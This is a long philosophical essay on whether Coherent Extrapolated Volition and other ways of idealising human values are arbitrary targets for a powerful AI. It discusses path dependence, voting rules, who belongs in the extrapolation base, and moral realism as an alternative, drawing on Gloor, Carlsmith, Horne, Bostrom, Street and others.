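Lukas Gloor's *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes in more detail what a person would face if she had to arrange her own idealisation. It distinguishes a reflection environment, the set of options she has, from a reflection strategy, how she uses them. Gloor's favourite environment is something like a cosy mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral about values and a virtual reality in which she can run experiments on copies of herself. She might find out what she would have valued if she had read the same philosophers in a different order or been born into a poorer family. In the end, she or a copy she trusts has to give the adviser a precise statement of her values.

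She has to choose the conditions for her reflection, and those conditions could affect the values she ends up with. If she reflects alone, she may become lonely and bored. If she brings friends, she may try to impress them or come to share their values out of sympathy. Without rivals to impress, she might think more honestly, or she might adopt lofty values that she could never live by in ordinary life. Because the outside world is paused, nobody needs rescuing, and someone who would have devoted her life to fighting poverty might come to treat ethics as a personal project, like a novel she had always meant to write. She might ask for an experiment on different kinds of pleasure and emerge centuries later having forgotten her ideals. Even the neutral adviser has to choose how to phrase things, and the phrasing could influence her.

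Gloor thinks that people who don't yet understand the options should keep an open mind and form no convictions until they have learned as much as they can. But the person reflecting can't do this forever, because reflection only ends if she eventually commits herself to something. And if she is competent to make all these judgements about the mansion, it's not clear why she isn't competent to have some moral convictions already. She may be much surer that it's wrong to torture animals than about how to schedule a thousand years of virtual reality.

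One commenter wonders how it could be safe to form convictions while we are so confused about things like consciousness, and when we might hear a persuasive argument tomorrow. Gloor replies that he uses "conviction" to mean little more than a view you are very confident you won't change your mind about. He doesn't mean anything like hard-coding a belief.

On Gloor's account, wishes about procedure no longer have automatic priority. Nora can refuse to read the novel because she cares about the poor, without first finding a theory of reflection that forbids it. She can still make mistakes, such as suppressing all her convictions because she assumes there are correct values for her to discover, and later realising that she would have reflected quite differently without that assumption. She stops checking for such mistakes when she is ready to rely on some conviction.

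However, Gloor doesn't offer a rule for when Nora should be ready. He thinks that no degree of open-mindedness is best for everyone, and that a person's values may be "under-defined", meaning that even all the facts about her don't pick out one set of values as hers. He doesn't object to this as long as she understands it and doesn't mind. But it is a problem for a theorist who wants idealisation to determine exactly what is valuable relative to Nora, because on Gloor's account there may be no fact about exactly what that is.

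### Making a standard

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by following an idealising theory to the end. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. According to the theory, you should do whatever you would do in exactly this situation. But you would try to do what you should, so the answer is circular. There is nobody better informed to consult, and you have to decide. Carlsmith notes that some theories avoid this circularity by relying on desires, which can arise without a decision. But he thinks it shows what goes wrong when people treat the ideal self as a substitute for the realist's independent truth.

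Carlsmith draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between active and passive ethics, though he allows that his view may differ from hers. Chang argues that when the reasons we are given don't settle a choice, we can sometimes create a new reason by committing ourselves to one of the options. Carlsmith similarly thinks that some choices create a standard rather than succeed or fail by matching an existing one. When Nora decides to trust the seminar and not the novel, she may be partly making the resulting values hers, rather than reporting which of the two reveals her true values.

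Carlsmith thinks this holds even if every procedure leads to the same self. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, because learning that he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions just gives him one more fact to respond to. On this view, ideal selves are advisers without final authority. Carlsmith likes to imagine a ghost that can travel anywhere and see what his actions do to people, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal. His trust fades when he imagines ghosts that build civilisations and become harder to understand. It starts to seem that he would have to decide whether they have gone wrong.

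If no standard tells Nora to choose the seminar, her choice may look arbitrary. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer to this, but he distinguishes creating a standard from merely picking. A donkey that picks between two identical bales of hay has no reason to mind if someone swaps them, whereas Nora would mind very much if someone swapped the seminar for the novel. Gloor compares morality to athletic fitness, which could mean having a marathon runner's body or a sprinter's. An athlete can know that neither is the one true kind of fitness and still train for the marathon with complete conviction.

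But the better we explain why Nora minds, the less she seems to be creating anything. If she chooses the seminar because she already cares about the poor, she is relying on her actual attitudes, which was the second of Carlsmith's options. If nothing she cares about favours the seminar, her choice starts to look like the donkey's. Gloor even says that once people see their options clearly, forming a conviction no longer feels like a choice, and they either find that they have one or they don't.

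Most important choices probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a young woman has good reasons to become a nurse and good reasons to become a cellist, and they don't settle the matter. She commits herself to the cello, and ten years later she has reasons to practise that she wouldn't otherwise have had, and a standard by which she can play badly. Choosing nursing wouldn't have been a mistake, but it would be odd to call her devotion to the cello a whim. Nora's choice of a procedure could be similar. Her existing concerns might rule out most of the options, and her commitment would then decide among the rest.

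The more serious worry is that people might create whatever standard is convenient. Ernesto, trapped under his boulder, could decide that keeping his hand matters more than staying alive. If such choices can't be mistaken, he isn't making a mistake, even though idealisation was meant to correct mistakes like his. We could say that a choice creates a standard only if the person would stand by it in a calmer moment. But that favours the judgments people make when calm, and Carlsmith has already asked what justifies this preference.

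A creating choice, then, is arbitrary in the sense that the person has no decisive reason to prefer it to every alternative, though it needn't be capricious. Many people could accept that about their own lives, as the cellist does. It is harder to accept about CEV, because whoever writes the first version of the procedure would be choosing for everyone else.

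## When ideal selves and different people disagree

Even if the designers of CEV can defend the idealisation procedure they picked, they may not have settled what the AI should do, because the procedure could give several answers for one person and different answers for different people. Somebody then needs a rule for choosing among the answers or combining them. Critics who press this point think the output is indeterminate and any rule for making it determinate is arbitrary. They can hold this view without objecting to the wants that go into the procedure or to the way the designers improve them.

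### One person, several advisers

Sobel later defended idealisation against Enoch, but in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) he raised four objections to the idea that your good is whatever you would want if you were fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether the same objections count against CEV.

One objection is that a person has too many ideal selves. A woman given full information at twenty may advise herself to join an orchestra and travel, while the same woman given it at sixty may advise herself to stay near her parents. Both advisers know exactly how each life would go, but they care about different things. Listening only to the sixty-year-old seems ad hoc, and combining their advice would require some way to weigh one's wishes against the other's.

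Sobel also doubts that anyone could become fully informed. He thinks you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave you unable to experience another without bias. The best way around this is for the ideal self to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering life as a nun while also remembering life as a professional gambler may be very different from being a nun. The process might also drive the ideal self mad. If we required her to stay sane, perhaps nobody who resembled the original woman would qualify.

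Sobel's remaining worry is that an ideal self who has experienced something close to perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. She might see ordinary life the way we would see our own lives after a terrible brain injury, and judge it by how far it falls short of hers.

Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) raises a similar doubt about whether one person could appreciate every life open to her. How good a life seems to her depends on her personality as well as on what she knows. The patience that lets her enjoy thirty years of restoring clocks may prevent her from seeing the appeal of trading shares, and more facts won't give her the temperaments suited to both lives at once.

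Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single ideal self with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of a person extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade with one another. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia. But no member can compare all the lives, and someone has to choose the members. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would probably be mad. Muehlhauser and Williamson think the parliament might be good enough for CEV, though perhaps not for a theory of value.

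They leave open whether the parliament would recommend suicide, and Yudkowsky argues in a comment on their article that it needn't. In experiments, people typically weigh a loss about two to two and a half times as heavily as an equal gain, and experimenters can exploit this to make them choose inconsistently. Yudkowsky thinks any coherent extrapolation would have to replace such comparisons with judgements of the outcomes themselves, and an adviser who judged outcomes would see an improvement in an ordinary life as a large gain. He also doubts that living a life always makes you a better judge of it, because a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea. That seems right, but somebody then has to decide which experiences inform a person's judgement and which corrupt it, as Nora did with the novel.

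Another commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person if we don't accept a human parliament as the final answer to conflicts between people. Muehlhauser and Williamson have shown one way to get a single answer from many selves, but other ways of combining the same selves might give different answers.

### The order in which arguments arrive

Reflection is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order in which you meet information, arguments and experiences. This can happen even to people who make no mistakes. Giovanni believed that he must save the drowning child, that he may buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose three Giovannis meet the beliefs one at a time, find each plausible, and reject whatever conflicts with what they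 already accept.

- The first hears about the drowning child, then the suit, then the claim that there is no difference. He rejects that claim and buys the suit.
- The second hears about the drowning child, then that there is no difference, then about the suit. He gives the money away.
- The third hears about the suit, then that there is no difference, then about the drowning child. He concludes that he may let the child drown.

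All three have considered the same claims, and each has ended up with a consistent view.

A better reasoner might go back and weigh all three beliefs together, however he came across them. This helps if he knows which belief he is surest of. But the order of the arguments may have changed the feelings he would use to weigh them. The second Giovanni, for example, may have spent ten years giving his money away among friends who do the same, and by now an expensive suit disgusts him.

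Nobody knows how sensitive careful human reflection is to such things. Yudkowsky accepts that it may be very sensitive. He thinks that different reasonable starting definitions of what people want might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and that a webcomic or a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect the outcome. This doesn't trouble him as long as every end point is a good place to live. It is a bigger problem for an idealising subjectivist, who needs to say which end point determines what is valuable.

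### Greenie's possible lives

In "Too many cooks" (*Synthese*, 2022), A. Horne argues that idealisation removes an advantage one might expect subjectivists to have over realists in dealing with ties. A realist may have to compare friendship with knowledge, which seem to have no common measure, but a subjectivist can compare how strongly you want each. Idealisation eliminates some options, like drinking petrol, but adds many others, like pineapple for a man who has never tasted it.

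Horne's main example is a woman called Greenie. She wants health, happiness, interesting work and good friends, and she wants very strongly to protect the environment. She could become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology, and perhaps none of these lives would be better for her than the others. But she could also become an eco-terrorist. She isn't thinking of blowing up power stations now, but she might find it exciting and meaningful, and make close friends among the other terrorists. As with Caligula, a realist can rule this life out and a subjectivist can't, so Greenie has more options on the subjectivist's view.

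If one ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives, she might find several equally attractive and have no advice about which to choose. If no single mind could appreciate them all, there are several ideal Greenies, and they would disapprove of each other. The conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life.

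Could we choose the Greenie whose values fit together most elegantly? Horne replies that if elegance matters whatever Greenie thinks of it, subjectivists aren't entitled to appeal to it. If it is instead part of what makes a self ideal, then all her ideal selves have already met the standard. Elegance would break the tie only if exactly one of them were more ideal than the rest, and there is little reason to expect that. (A terrorist who cares about only one thing might do rather well.)

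A more appealing suggestion is to choose the ideal self who is closest to the actual Greenie. But closeness could depend on how many of her values survive, how strongly she holds them, or how long she has held them, and several selves might be equally close even if we agreed on a measure. Besides, we idealise people because they are often mistaken, so it's odd to favour a self for resembling the one who makes the mistakes. Horne adds that every ideal Greenie is equally Greenie, and that none has a better claim on her than the others. This seems hasty. If one of them no longer wants to look after her elderly parents, because saving forests satisfies her other desires so well, the actual Greenie could reasonably feel that this woman has lost something that mattered. But that would rule out a few candidates at most, leaving many.

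Horne then considers letting the ideal selves vote. The extreme lives would probably lose, since most of the other selves would rank them low, and Greenie would end up with a moderate life. Horne is fairly confident that experts on voting could find a workable rule, but thinks the result would have too little connection with Greenie. Greenie could never work out how the vote would go. Even if someone told her, she might not care, because the selves who voted for the winner may have done so for conflicting reasons. This is a problem for subjectivists, who wanted a person's reasons to be able to move her. Greenie's inability to work out the result is less of a problem for CEV, since an AI could count the votes, but the worry that she might not care about the result applies to CEV too.

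Horne prefers a solution modelled on trusteeship. Suppose Greenie, as she actually is, could survey all her ideal selves and choose which one to become. She should do whatever that self would want her to. Like a trustee, the chosen self would use its own judgement about her interests rather than simply take her instructions. Horne thinks people already reason a little like this, for example when someone turns down a high-powered job because she doesn't want to become the person she would have to be to succeed in it.

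Greenie seems a poor final judge, since her ignorance and inconsistency are why we wanted to idealise her. Horne replies to this objection that idealisation has already dealt with those faults. Every self on the list is informed and coherent, so there is nothing wrong with letting Greenie choose among them.

This is a good answer if there is a fact about whom Greenie would choose, and Horne acknowledges that the solution depends on there being one. But the original problem returns if she would choose the marine biologist after meeting her first, and the banker after meeting him on a day when her rent was due. She might also choose the terrorist. Horne imagines her looking at the terrorist self and suddenly realising that this is what she has wanted all along. Trusteeship may settle what Greenie has reason to do, but other people would hardly want an AI to act on her choice if she chose the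 terrorist.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to give more than one answer, and he used spread, muddle and distance to judge how much to trust its answers. He called these measures ad hoc and hoped to replace them with something more principled.

An unpredictable wish has a lot of spread. An AI might predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, because the answer depends on chance, on facts the AI doesn't have, or on a calculation it can't complete. Path dependence would also produce spread. If Giovanni buys the suit after hearing the arguments in some orders and gives the money away after hearing them in others, the AI can't predict a single extrapolated wish about the money.

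If you would refuse a banana when you had one but complain that you wanted one when you had none, your wish is muddled, and you won't be satisfied whether or not you get a banana.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, and one at a medium distance would seem obvious after a long education. You would find a wish at a long distance incomprehensible, as ordinary Joe did when his enormous self recommended the tiny mirrored machines.

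All three weaken a wish's influence on the AI, much more so if the wish is to make something happen than to prevent it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, it needs less agreement to steer humanity away from a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. If spread and muddle become too great, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down.

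This lets CEV work despite a good deal of disagreement. The conservationist and the terrorist both want clean rivers, so the AI could clean the rivers without deciding which of them Greenie should become. Yudkowsky also hopes that wishes will cohere more than they now seem to, because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes. He also expects the wishes of people who hate each other, such as hostile Israelis and Palestinians, to tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as he says Gandhi did, reinforce each other.

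Even with these measures, the designers must decide how much agreement is enough. Because strong wishes count for more than weak ones, the AI must also compare the strength of different people's wishes. This is difficult because a quiet person may want something just as much as someone who talks of nothing else. The designers could give everyone's strongest wish the same weight, but then a man who cares about little except his lawn would have his wishes about it count as much as a refugee's wish to go home.

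If people's wishes don't cohere, Yudkowsky would allow the designers to try another plausible definition of what humanity wants. They might extrapolate people a little further, or perform two of the steps in a different order. He thinks the project as a whole can make about three attempts before it starts to look incompetent. The limit matters because designers who are free to keep changing the definition until people agree will eventually find some agreement, whether or not it means anything.

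Arbital adds that if a procedure couldn't find even a shared wish not to be turned into paperclips, we should suspect the procedure. This is surely right, but it means that the designers are using their existing beliefs about people to choose a definition of what people want.

### Nine people and a valley

Suppose nine people have to decide what to do with an uninhabited valley. They have all gone through the same idealisation procedure, and an AI knows exactly what each of them would want.

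- Four want to leave it wild, and would rather have a village than a city.
- Three want to build a city, and would rather have a village than leave the valley wild.
- Two want to build a village, and would rather have a city than leave the valley wild.

The obvious ways of combining their wishes give different results.

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices wins | Wild 4, city 3, village 2 | Wild |
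| Eliminate the option with fewest first choices, then vote again | Village goes out; city 5, wild 4 | City |
| Borda count: 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second, 0 for a third | Village 11, wild 8, city 8 | Village |
| Compare the options two at a time | Village beats wild 5 to 4 and beats city 6 to 3 | Village |

All of these rules count everyone equally. Nobody is ignorant or confused, and everyone's preferences are known. Yet the nine people could get a wilderness, a city or a village, depending on the rule.

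The village has the strongest case, since a majority prefers it to each of the alternatives. But such an option doesn't always exist. If one person ranks wild above village above city, another ranks village above city above wild, and a third ranks city above wild above village, then wild beats village, village beats city, and city beats wild, each by two to one. Comparing the options two at a time also ignores how much people care. The four who love the wilderness might be heartbroken to lose it, while the other five only slightly prefer the village.

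The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these difficulties are general. No rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and there is no dictator, whose preferences always prevail. CEV doesn't have to obey Arrow's conditions, because it also considers how strong people's wishes are. But then it has to compare those strengths, and we saw that there is more than one way to do that.

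A choice among voting rules needn't be capricious, because people can give good reasons for preferring the Borda count or for rejecting a rule that picks an option most people like least. Perhaps several rules will remain defensible, just as traffic can work equally well on the left or the right. But the choice of rule matters much more to the nine than the side of the road they drive on, because it could decide whether they get a city or a wilderness. The losers would have less to complain about if the designers had picked the rule before anyone could tell whom it would favour.

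Designers may also adopt a rule for combining people's views without noticing. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe that work on aligning AI with human values tends to handle disagreement by combining views, often only implicitly.

An AI built on CEV acts where people's wishes agree. These nine disagree, so instead of holding a vote, it might leave the valley wild. But five of the nine would have preferred either alternative. If the AI needed a bare majority to change anything, those five could replace the wilderness. If it needed two thirds, they would be one person short. And if somebody had built a village there the year before, the same two-thirds rule would protect the village.

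So leaving things alone isn't neutral. Yudkowsky requires more agreement to act than to prevent action out of caution, which makes sense when the AI might have misread people but less sense in the valley, where it has misread nobody. In the same essay, he comes to worry that his rules about agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' original choices. For example, if every change requires a compromise, people who want to stop compromising must first compromise on that. He decides that such rules probably belong in a world people might later choose, and that the initial design should include them only if they don't get in the way.

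The default is often harmless. If people can't agree about pizza toppings, they can each order their own. But a commenter on Arbital's page points out that many people also have preferences about the world as a whole, and that satisfying one person's uses up resources others would have used differently. The nine can't each have their own version of the valley, for example.

The default matters even when people bargain. In Bostrom's parliament, as he first described it, if the members fail to agree, a lottery gives each an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with this, which Yudkowsky accepted in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose that 99% of people would create a heaven, worth 1 to each ordinary person, and the other 1% would create a hell worth −100. For an ordinary person the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing.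 Ordinary people would therefore accept almost any deal to avoid it, so the people who would do the most harm have the most bargaining power and could demand nearly everything, even though everyone has an equal chance in the lottery.

### Whose wants count

Suppose the two people who want a village are children, and the designers count only adults. Of the remaining seven people, four want a wilderness and three want a city, and the wilderness wins under every rule in the table. The result is now determinate, but the children can complain that nobody consulted them. Counting all nine people excluded nobody, but the rules gave different results. Unfair exclusion and indeterminacy are therefore separate objections, and designers can address either without addressing the other.

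The set of beings whose attitudes the AI idealises and combines is called the extrapolation base, and in CEV it consists of all living human beings. Arbital considers why it shouldn't include other mammals. One answer is that giving them a say might be a mistake we couldn't undo, whereas if it would be right to include them, our own extrapolated wishes would lead the AI to do so anyway. Another is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. The animals might outvote us and choose a world in which they rule like gods over other, suffering animals.

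But as Arbital recognises, the programmers could use the same arguments for excluding pigs to exclude everyone outside their own project, which is nearly all of humanity. They could say that including strangers might be a mistake, that the strangers' extrapolated wishes might be horrible, and that if it would be right to include strangers, extrapolating the programmers' own wishes would lead to that anyway.

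Arbital therefore relies mainly on a political difference. Humans, unlike pigs, can object to a project that ignores them, withdraw their support, or start a fight over who controls it. "Everyone alive now" is also a Schelling point, an option people may settle on without much negotiation because each expects the others to choose it. The dead can't object to being left out, and the living can decide to consult them if that seems fair.

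Like pigs, babies and people in uncontacted tribes can't protest being left out, but Arbital includes them. The reasons for including them are that it would be unkind to ignore living people just because they are powerless, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might be offended, and that counting all living people keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons seem to apply to pigs as well. The other two don't, but it would be strange if a baby deserved a say only because it has relatives and is easy to classify.

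The commenter on Arbital's page doubts that living humans are such a natural stopping point. One person might want to count every creature whose wishes we could plausibly extrapolate. A rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to include future generations. If the aim is to prevent conflict, it might be better to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to sabotage the project. That would probably favour researchers, investors and regulators, who could do the most damage, so it may not be the fairest division.

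Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society holds no single view, only the various results of combining people's views in different ways. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. Baum insists that they must make these decisions at the start and can't leave them to the AI, because any process for reconsidering who takes part can consult only those who already do. For example, women first won the vote in the United States and elsewhere because men voted to give it to them.

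Yudkowsky would like CEV to expand in much the same way, starting with humanity and letting the extrapolated majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees. The history of voting gives him some encouragement, since men did eventually give women the vote. But women had to wait, and if men had refused even after careful reflection, the procedure would have given women no remedy. Arbital suggests that if our extrapolated wishes wouldn't include animals, then it wasn't right to include them. That follows if what is right depends on what humans would want on reflection, but someone who thinks pigs matter regardless of what we would want has no reason to accept the conclusion.

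*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would include all sentient beings directly. It also covers animals and digital minds that don't exist yet. Once they exist, their interests would count in their own right, not just to the extent that humans wanted them to. Moret writes for readers who already believe that all sentient beings deserve moral consideration, and claims only that this gives us strong reasons to try the proposal in some situations, though other considerations might outweigh those reasons.

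Critics worry that ants would outvote us, or that designers would have to satisfy some future creature with enormous needs. Moret replies that the AI would act on what ants would want after extrapolation, which might be very different from what they want now. This may ease the worry about being outvoted, but it makes it harder to see why the extrapolated preferences should have anything to do with ants. What a dying dog would want if it knew everything didn't seem to matter, and an ant would have to change much more than a dog to know everything.

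Perhaps we should separate whether a being has a say from whether it matters. Good doctors do everything they can for a newborn baby without asking what the baby would want after informed reflection. Similarly, an AI could give great weight to a pig's pain without extrapolating what the pig would want. The hope expressed on Arbital is that CEV would protect animals even if most people didn't care about them, because a small group who cared strongly could prevail over a majority who had little to gain from hurting animals. If that is right, leaving pigs out of the extrapolation base may do them little harm. But their safety would depend on how strongly some people cared about them, and Moret wants to give them more security than that.

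Future people raise a different problem. They may vastly outnumber us, and Baum notes that people tend to care less about future generations than about their own. If only the living count, they may use up resources that their descendants will need. But the designers can't ask future people what they want, and who will exist depends partly on what the AI does. If it built a city in the valley, children raised there would be glad of it. Counting everyone who will ever live would also reward any group that expects to have many descendants. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people might try to bias an AI by changing the make-up of society, through policies on fertility or even genocide.

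Some exclusions may be justified. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of humanity, however carefully extrapolated, would be happy to keep artificial minds as slaves. It proposes giving the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project a single vote on whether to accept the result. If they reject it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. Anyone who thinks it is all right to disregard others can hardly object when the AI disregards him. This is a good answer to would-be slave owners, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Baum also points out that designers who want to exclude dangerous people must first define who is dangerous, and that societies have changed their minds many times about who is mad.

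Designers who decide not to combine people's wishes would still have to answer some of these questions. As Baum notes, an AI that follows a moral theory chosen by its programmers needs a rule on whether future generations count, and perhaps on whether the AI itself counts. If the theory requires maximising welfare, the AI also needs a rule on whether to include the welfare of pigs.

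## Whether aiming at stance-independent truth avoids the charge

If a pig's pain is bad whatever anybody wants, designers don't need to decide whose attitudes make it bad. A robust realist can say something similar about most of the choices that expose CEV to the charge of arbitrariness, and she could try to build an AI that aims at stance-independent truths instead of at what an improved humanity would want.

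A realist, who believes in stance-independent moral truth, can say that Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people even if nothing he wants gives him one. She can explain why we should trust informed and impartial people, just as someone who believes that the time doesn't depend on what watches show can explain why we should change a watch's battery. And if the seminar makes Nora generous while the novel makes her selfish, the realist can say that one of them has distorted her judgement.

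### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns against giving a powerful AI the values we now hold. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Sixteenth-century Parisians enjoyed watching cats burn, and Bostrom thinks we very likely have at least one grave moral misconception too. Locking in our present convictions might make that mistake permanent. He therefore prefers "indirect normativity", in which designers describe how to find the right values and leave the AI to do most of the work of finding them.

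An alternative to CEV is to give the AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right, which Bostrom calls moral rightness. Häggström (2014) explains the hope that a superintelligence might work out what is right where humans have struggled. Bostrom points out that designers would no longer have to decide how much agreement the AI needs, how far people should have "grown up together", or whom to include in the extrapolation base. The AI would also do the right thing even if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be horrible.

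One risk is that the designers explain "morally right" badly and the AI does something very wrong. Yudkowsky's chess programmer had this problem when the philosophy student told him to make good moves. Bostrom replies that CEV relies on difficult concepts too, and that an AI with a general grasp of language might work out what we mean by "morally right", as it would have to work out what we mean by "knew more". There may also be no moral truths of the kind realists believe in, in which case *Superintelligence* suggests that the AI should fall back on CEV or shut down.

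Bostrom's more serious worry is that the AI might succeed. If the true moral theory requires us to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might take us apart and use the material for something that produces more pleasure, since human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce it.

Bostrom therefore considers a second target, moral permissibility. The AI would choose, from the actions it is morally permitted to take, the one that humanity's CEV would prefer. If morality forbids only things like murder and theft, this leaves plenty of room for what people want. But if morality requires the best possible outcome, only the best action is permissible, and people's preferences may have no effect on what the AI does.

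Bostrom imagines a compromise in which the AI devotes almost the whole accessible universe to pleasure but keeps the Milky Way for us. This would sacrifice roughly one galaxy in a hundred billion. He is inclined to prefer this compromise, although the hedonist theory in the example condemns it. A strict hedonist will answer that a galaxy could hold a vast amount of pleasure, and that taking it for ourselves is an enormous wrong however many other galaxies there are. Anyone who still wants to keep the Milky Way gives moral truth great weight, but also wants the AI to give some independent weight to what people want.

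### Facts with nothing behind them

Parfit complained that a subjectivist's reasons eventually lead back to a desire that nothing supports, but a realist's explanations come to an end too. If you ask her why you shouldn't stamp on someone's foot, she will say that it would hurt. If you ask why that counts against it, she may say that pain is bad, and if you ask why pain is bad, she will probably say that it just is.

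The realist can reply that calling this fact arbitrary is a kind of category mistake. A judge's sentence can be arbitrary because judges are supposed to have reasons for their sentences. But nobody decided that pain would be bad, so there was no decision that needed a reason. Similarly, physicists may never explain why some basic law of nature holds, but this wouldn't make the law arbitrary.

This is a good reply, but a subjectivist can use much of it too. Nobody decides to like caramel either, and the liking at least has an evolutionary explanation, whereas the realist's basic fact has none. If lacking a further reason deprives something of authority, the realist's basic facts lack authority too. If it is a defect only in attitudes, the realist has to explain why, and the caramel example suggests that it isn't always a defect even in attitudes.

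However, the subjectivist also relies on an unexplained principle. Suppose you would want to learn the piano if you knew what playing it was like. The subjectivist has to explain why that gives you a reason to learn. She might say that this is simply what it is to have a reason. But the realist could give the same answer when asked why pain gives you a reason to avoid it, and neither answer would satisfy someone who doubted it. Each seems to need at least one claim about reasons that they can't derive from anything else.

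The realist may need many more unexplained facts. Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves included dozens of items, and the realist might have to say that each just is good. She also needs facts about how they compare. If friendship and knowledge are both valuable, there might be an exact amount of knowledge that makes up for losing a friend, but it would be strange for that amount to be fixed for no reason. If there is no exact amount, some choices between friendship and knowledge have no single right answer, and an AI that aimed at the truth would still have to pick. A realist who thinks only pleasure matters avoids most of these problems, but her theory might lead an AI to take humans apart to produce more pleasure.

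So realism still has unexplained starting points, but they apply to everyone. Two subjectivists with different basic attitudes may disagree about what to pursue and each be right relative to herself, but if two realists disagree about whether pain is bad, at least one of them is wrong.

### Maximising helium

If the basic truths about value have no explanation, it may seem that they could be anything. Carlsmith asks whether it could turn out that you should maximise helium. Suppose philosophers one day prove this. Everyone follows the proof and understands everything about helium, but nobody can see anything good about having more of it. Some people ignore the discovery, while others dutifully build helium factories and try to raise their children to like it.

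Some realists think this story makes no sense. On their view, anyone who fully understood why a thing was good would be drawn to it, so if helium really were the highest good, we would come to love it. But then any creature that understood the truth about value would have to be drawn to what is good, whatever it wanted before. It's hard to see how this could happen to Clippy, which understands everything and wants only paperclips. Other realists think you can know what you ought to do and not care at all. They can account for Clippy, but they have to allow that we might never care about what we ought to do.

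In *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that realists needn't accept that the truth could be anything, because the fundamental truths about value are necessary and couldn't have been different. If it's false that we should maximise helium, it could never have been true. He adds that if we know these truths at all, we know them by thinking and not by observation.

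This answers the complaint that value might just as easily have been different, which made God's commands look arbitrary. It doesn't show that we know which claims about value are true. A large number is either necessarily prime or necessarily not prime, but it is reasonable to be unsure which until someone has checked. A realist may reply that the helium theory is as easy to reject as the claim that 4 is prime. Perhaps it is, but we reject it because helium seems so obviously pointless, and we need some reason to think that what seems pointless to human beings is a good guide to what is pointless.

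The question matters more for an AI than for a person. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research group Forethought, distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Alice might help the poor because she cares about them, and carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might help them because she thinks it is the best thing to do, and stop if she learned that it wasn't. Philosophers call the second motive a desire to do good *de dicto*. Most people have at best a mixture of the two, so if philosophers discovered a moral truth as strange as the one about helium, most people would probably ignore it. An AI aimed at moral rightness would have only the second motive, so it would start making helium immediately.

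CEV can also produce alien results, as when Joe's enormous self recommended the tiny mirrored machines. Its designers can limit this, for example by giving less weight to wishes that people can't yet understand. A realist could impose similar limits for safety, but she has no reason to expect the truth to fall within them.

### Evolution's influence

In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Street argues that if realism about value were true, we would have little reason to trust our sense of what is good or pointless.

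1. Natural selection has had a great influence on what human beings value.
2. If there are stance-independent truths about value, this influence is either related to them or it isn't.
3. If it isn't, evolution has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they had ended up anywhere near it.
4. If it is related, this is presumably because our ancestors did better by detecting truths about value.
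5. But there is a better explanation of why our ancestors valued what they did, and it doesn't mention such truths.
6. So realists must either doubt most of what they believe about value or accept a bad scientific explanation.

The better explanation is that some values made our ancestors behave in ways that left more descendants. Parents who felt they had to look after their children had more surviving children than parents who didn't, and this would have been true whether or not anyone really has a reason to look after children. Street thinks her own view avoids the dilemma because, if truths about value depend on our attitudes, it's no coincidence that our attitudes are a fairly good guide to them.

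In a 2010 reply, Enoch accepts that our ancestors didn't detect truths about value, but he suggests another explanation for why our values roughly match those truths. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of the things that help us survive will be good too. Evolution favours creatures that value such things, so it would have pushed our beliefs about value somewhere near the truth, and careful thought can correct the remaining errors.

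One objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs Street was questioning. Realists answer that we can't defend any of our faculties without relying on some of them. For example, you can't show that your eyes are reliable without looking at anything.

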